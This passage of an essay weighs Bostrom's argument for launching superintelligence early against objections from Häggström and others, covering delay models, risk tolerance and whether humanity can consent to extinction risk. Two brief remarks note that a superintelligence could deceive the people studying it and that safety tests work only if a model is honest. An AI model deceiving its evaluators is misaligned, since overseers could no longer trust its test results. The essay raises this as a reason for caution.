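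The early burst of progress is a plausible assumption, since engineers learned more about the Comet from testing a fuselage in a water tank than from theory. But a superintelligence could deceive the people studying it.

He also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its risk. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight times in ten. Even five passes in a row would multiply the odds of the lower risk against the higher one by only 1.8. Passing such tests therefore cannot show that a system is safe, although the tests can expose a terrible one.

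Bostrom warns of many ways a pause could go wrong. An early pause might achieve nothing and make people unwilling to pause later. Work could move to militaries or less careful countries. Better chips could accumulate during the pause and make progress explosive afterwards. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He thinks a pause is least dangerous when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

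### Bostrom's own caveats

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. He told one reader that he picked the 1,400-year figure "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He told another that it could be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable.

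These warnings are fair, but the paper's own wording makes the misreading easy. The table with the 97 per cent figure is titled "Acceptable AI-risk", and according to the abstract, high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting".

In the same discussion, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He had also planned to analyse the best timing for humanity's long-term survival, but set that aside because the paper was already long.

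### If future people count

That missing analysis could greatly change the answer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-time risk of launching superintelligence with the other dangers humanity faces while waiting. According to Bostrom's summary, people should delay the launch until safety is no longer improving faster than those dangers accumulate.

Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive, and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying it each year. Superintelligence again starts with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, and a successful launch ends the other dangers. The best delay is then about 29 years, by which time the risk from superintelligence is below 1 per cent. The best delay was 8 months on Bostrom's simplest person-affecting model, because each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which is much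 higher than the yearly risk to humanity. If the other dangers had a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, the best delay would be about 8 years.

Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than that, which fits Bostrom's results.

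Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One LessWrong reader reran *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those who come after them. In the 20 per cent case, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months, which would reduce their own life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk of extinction from about 19 to 6 per cent. The same reader found that Bostrom's published delay of 14.3 years for a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year should be 31.4 years, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.

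According to Bostrom's summary, the economist Charles Jones argued in 2016 that safety is a luxury good, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but an extra year of life stays valuable. It can therefore be right for a rich society to slow growth or direct research towards safety. This supports Crawford's concession that a rich and healthy society should tolerate less risk than a poor one.

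In 2024 Jones asked how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth diminishes. If unlimited wealth could make life at most a sixth better than it is now, the break-even risk of extinction is 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent, however fast the economy grows. If instead every doubling of income added a tenth of life's present value, a thousandfold increase in income would double that value, and the break-even risk would be 50 per cent. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes, so Bostrom's conclusion depends more on the cure for ageing than on wealth.

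Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same idea in 2020 to argue for faster growth. He suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", when it can already destroy itself but cannot yet afford much protection. If this period ends when incomes have quadrupled, it will last about 139 years at 1 per cent growth and 70 years at 2 per cent. With a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of extinction, humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the longer period and a 70 per cent chance of surviving the shorter one. Faster growth would still be safer if it raised the yearly risk to 0.7 per cent, but not if it raised the risk to 1 per cent.

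This is a good argument for growth that pays for protection before the worst dangers arrive. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because the technology that would make people rich is also the main danger, and it could arrive before they have spent the money on protection.

### How well the surgery comparison fits

Bostrom's heart patient has months to live, but the average person in his model has 40 years. That person is more like a healthy middle-aged adult, and few healthy adults would accept a 20 per cent chance of dying in surgery next week, even for a much longer life. Humanity as a whole is not terminally ill, because children replace the people who die and the species could continue for a very long time.

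Eight billion patients would also undergo the operation together, but they would want it at different times. By Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone with 5 years left to live should favour launching once it is down to 65 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is down to 13 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and adds that if a society gave extra weight to the worse off, its best launch date would probably be earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. But the poor may also be the last to receive a cure.

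A patient can ask how many people died in similar operations. For heart transplants, that record began with failures. The first person to receive another human's heart, in 1967, lived for 18 days, and so many early patients died that most surgeons stopped doing transplants for about a decade, until better drugs made them safer. Surgeons could learn from these failures because each one killed a single patient, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence might leave no one to try again.

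Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, adds in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that developers' safety tests are no substitute for such a record. He points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter. The tests also work only if the model is honest, which is part of what they are supposed to establish.

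Patients often have other treatments available. Bostrom agrees that drugs against ageing would be a strong reason to delay superintelligence. If they cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent, he says, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. He tests how such a breakthrough would change the best time to launch superintelligence, but does not estimate how likely the breakthrough is. His case for haste is much stronger if superintelligence is the only likely cure.

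### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's answers

In his later essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the paper a shock because Bostrom had been a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. The essay makes three main objections.

The first objection is that Bostrom ignores future generations. Häggström says that by stating that he considers only living people, Bostrom can make a reckless case and then disown it, and that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. On LessWrong, Bostrom replied to similar complaints from readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that his earlier papers had taken the opposite perspective, and that governments come closer to benefiting current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. They spend much more on services for the living than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they leave large debts to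 their successors.

This shows that governments care less about the future, but not that they care nothing for it. One of Bostrom's critics replied that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people remained happy. The critic also pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a remote chance of immortality. For example, a generation with 40 years left would accept a 90 per cent risk of extinction for a 10 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, since the gamble gives an expected 140 years. Advocates of progress often cite what past generations left to us, but if people in 1800 had taken such a gamble, probably nobody would be alive today to benefit.

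Häggström's second objection is that the model replaces what people want with a count of healthy years. He thinks an average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and would probably find the question absurd. This is a guess, not a survey result. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that people do not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly, although many do after thinking about a long future.

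Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study supports his point that old people value more life, but it also implies that these patients thought a year in excellent health was worth at most about 1.09 times a year in their current state (12/11). That is far less than the two or ten times in some of his calculations. Relatives and others who spoke for them underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up time, which is a good reason to ask people instead of calculating on their behalf.

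Bostrom told his critics that wanting one's children to flourish is a reason to delay superintelligence, but wanting one's parents to live is a reason to develop it sooner. He expects these reasons to roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that the argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

The third objection concerns consent, which Häggström says Bostrom never mentions. A LessWrong reader similarly complained that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that an analysis can inform whoever makes the choice without settling who should make it. This is true, but a heart patient who learns the odds can refuse the surgery.

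### Consent to a risk imposed on everyone

In medicine, consent is valid only under certain conditions. The patient must be capable of deciding. The doctor must explain the operation, its serious risks and likely benefits, and the alternatives, including doing nothing. The patient must understand the explanation, choose without pressure, and be free to refuse or change their mind. Parents usually decide for young children, but they must act in the child's interest.

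Superintelligence could meet few of these conditions. Nobody can state the risk with any confidence, since informed people's estimates run from under 1 per cent to over 95 per cent. A range that wide would give a patient little basis for deciding on surgery. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, generally too young to consent for themselves, and nobody could withdraw after a failed launch.

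Häggström accepts in his 2025 paper that the medical rule of informed consent cannot simply be extended to everyone. If each of eight billion people had a veto, a single refusal would stop any project that affected them all, and much past progress would have been impossible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to using the term informed consent when some people have no veto, because they cannot opt out. Häggström therefore proposes democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In the later essay, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

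Governments impose risks without individual consent when they build dams or set speed limits. People generally tolerate this because the risks are small, the benefits are shared, injured people can seek compensation, and voters can reverse the decision. A mistake with superintelligence might leave no voters alive to reverse it. An election in one country would also exclude foreigners, who would face the same danger.

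Bostrom's best reply is that a ban also imposes a risk, because dying people may lose their only chance of a cure. Governments that forbid or delay superintelligence owe those people a justification, just as drug regulators owed one to people with AIDS. But a dying patient's right to try a dangerous drug has never included a right to expose everyone else to its risks, as developing superintelligence would.

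That leaves room for accepting a small enough risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström gives no number but thinks the present risk is far above any he would accept. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release had a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below one half.
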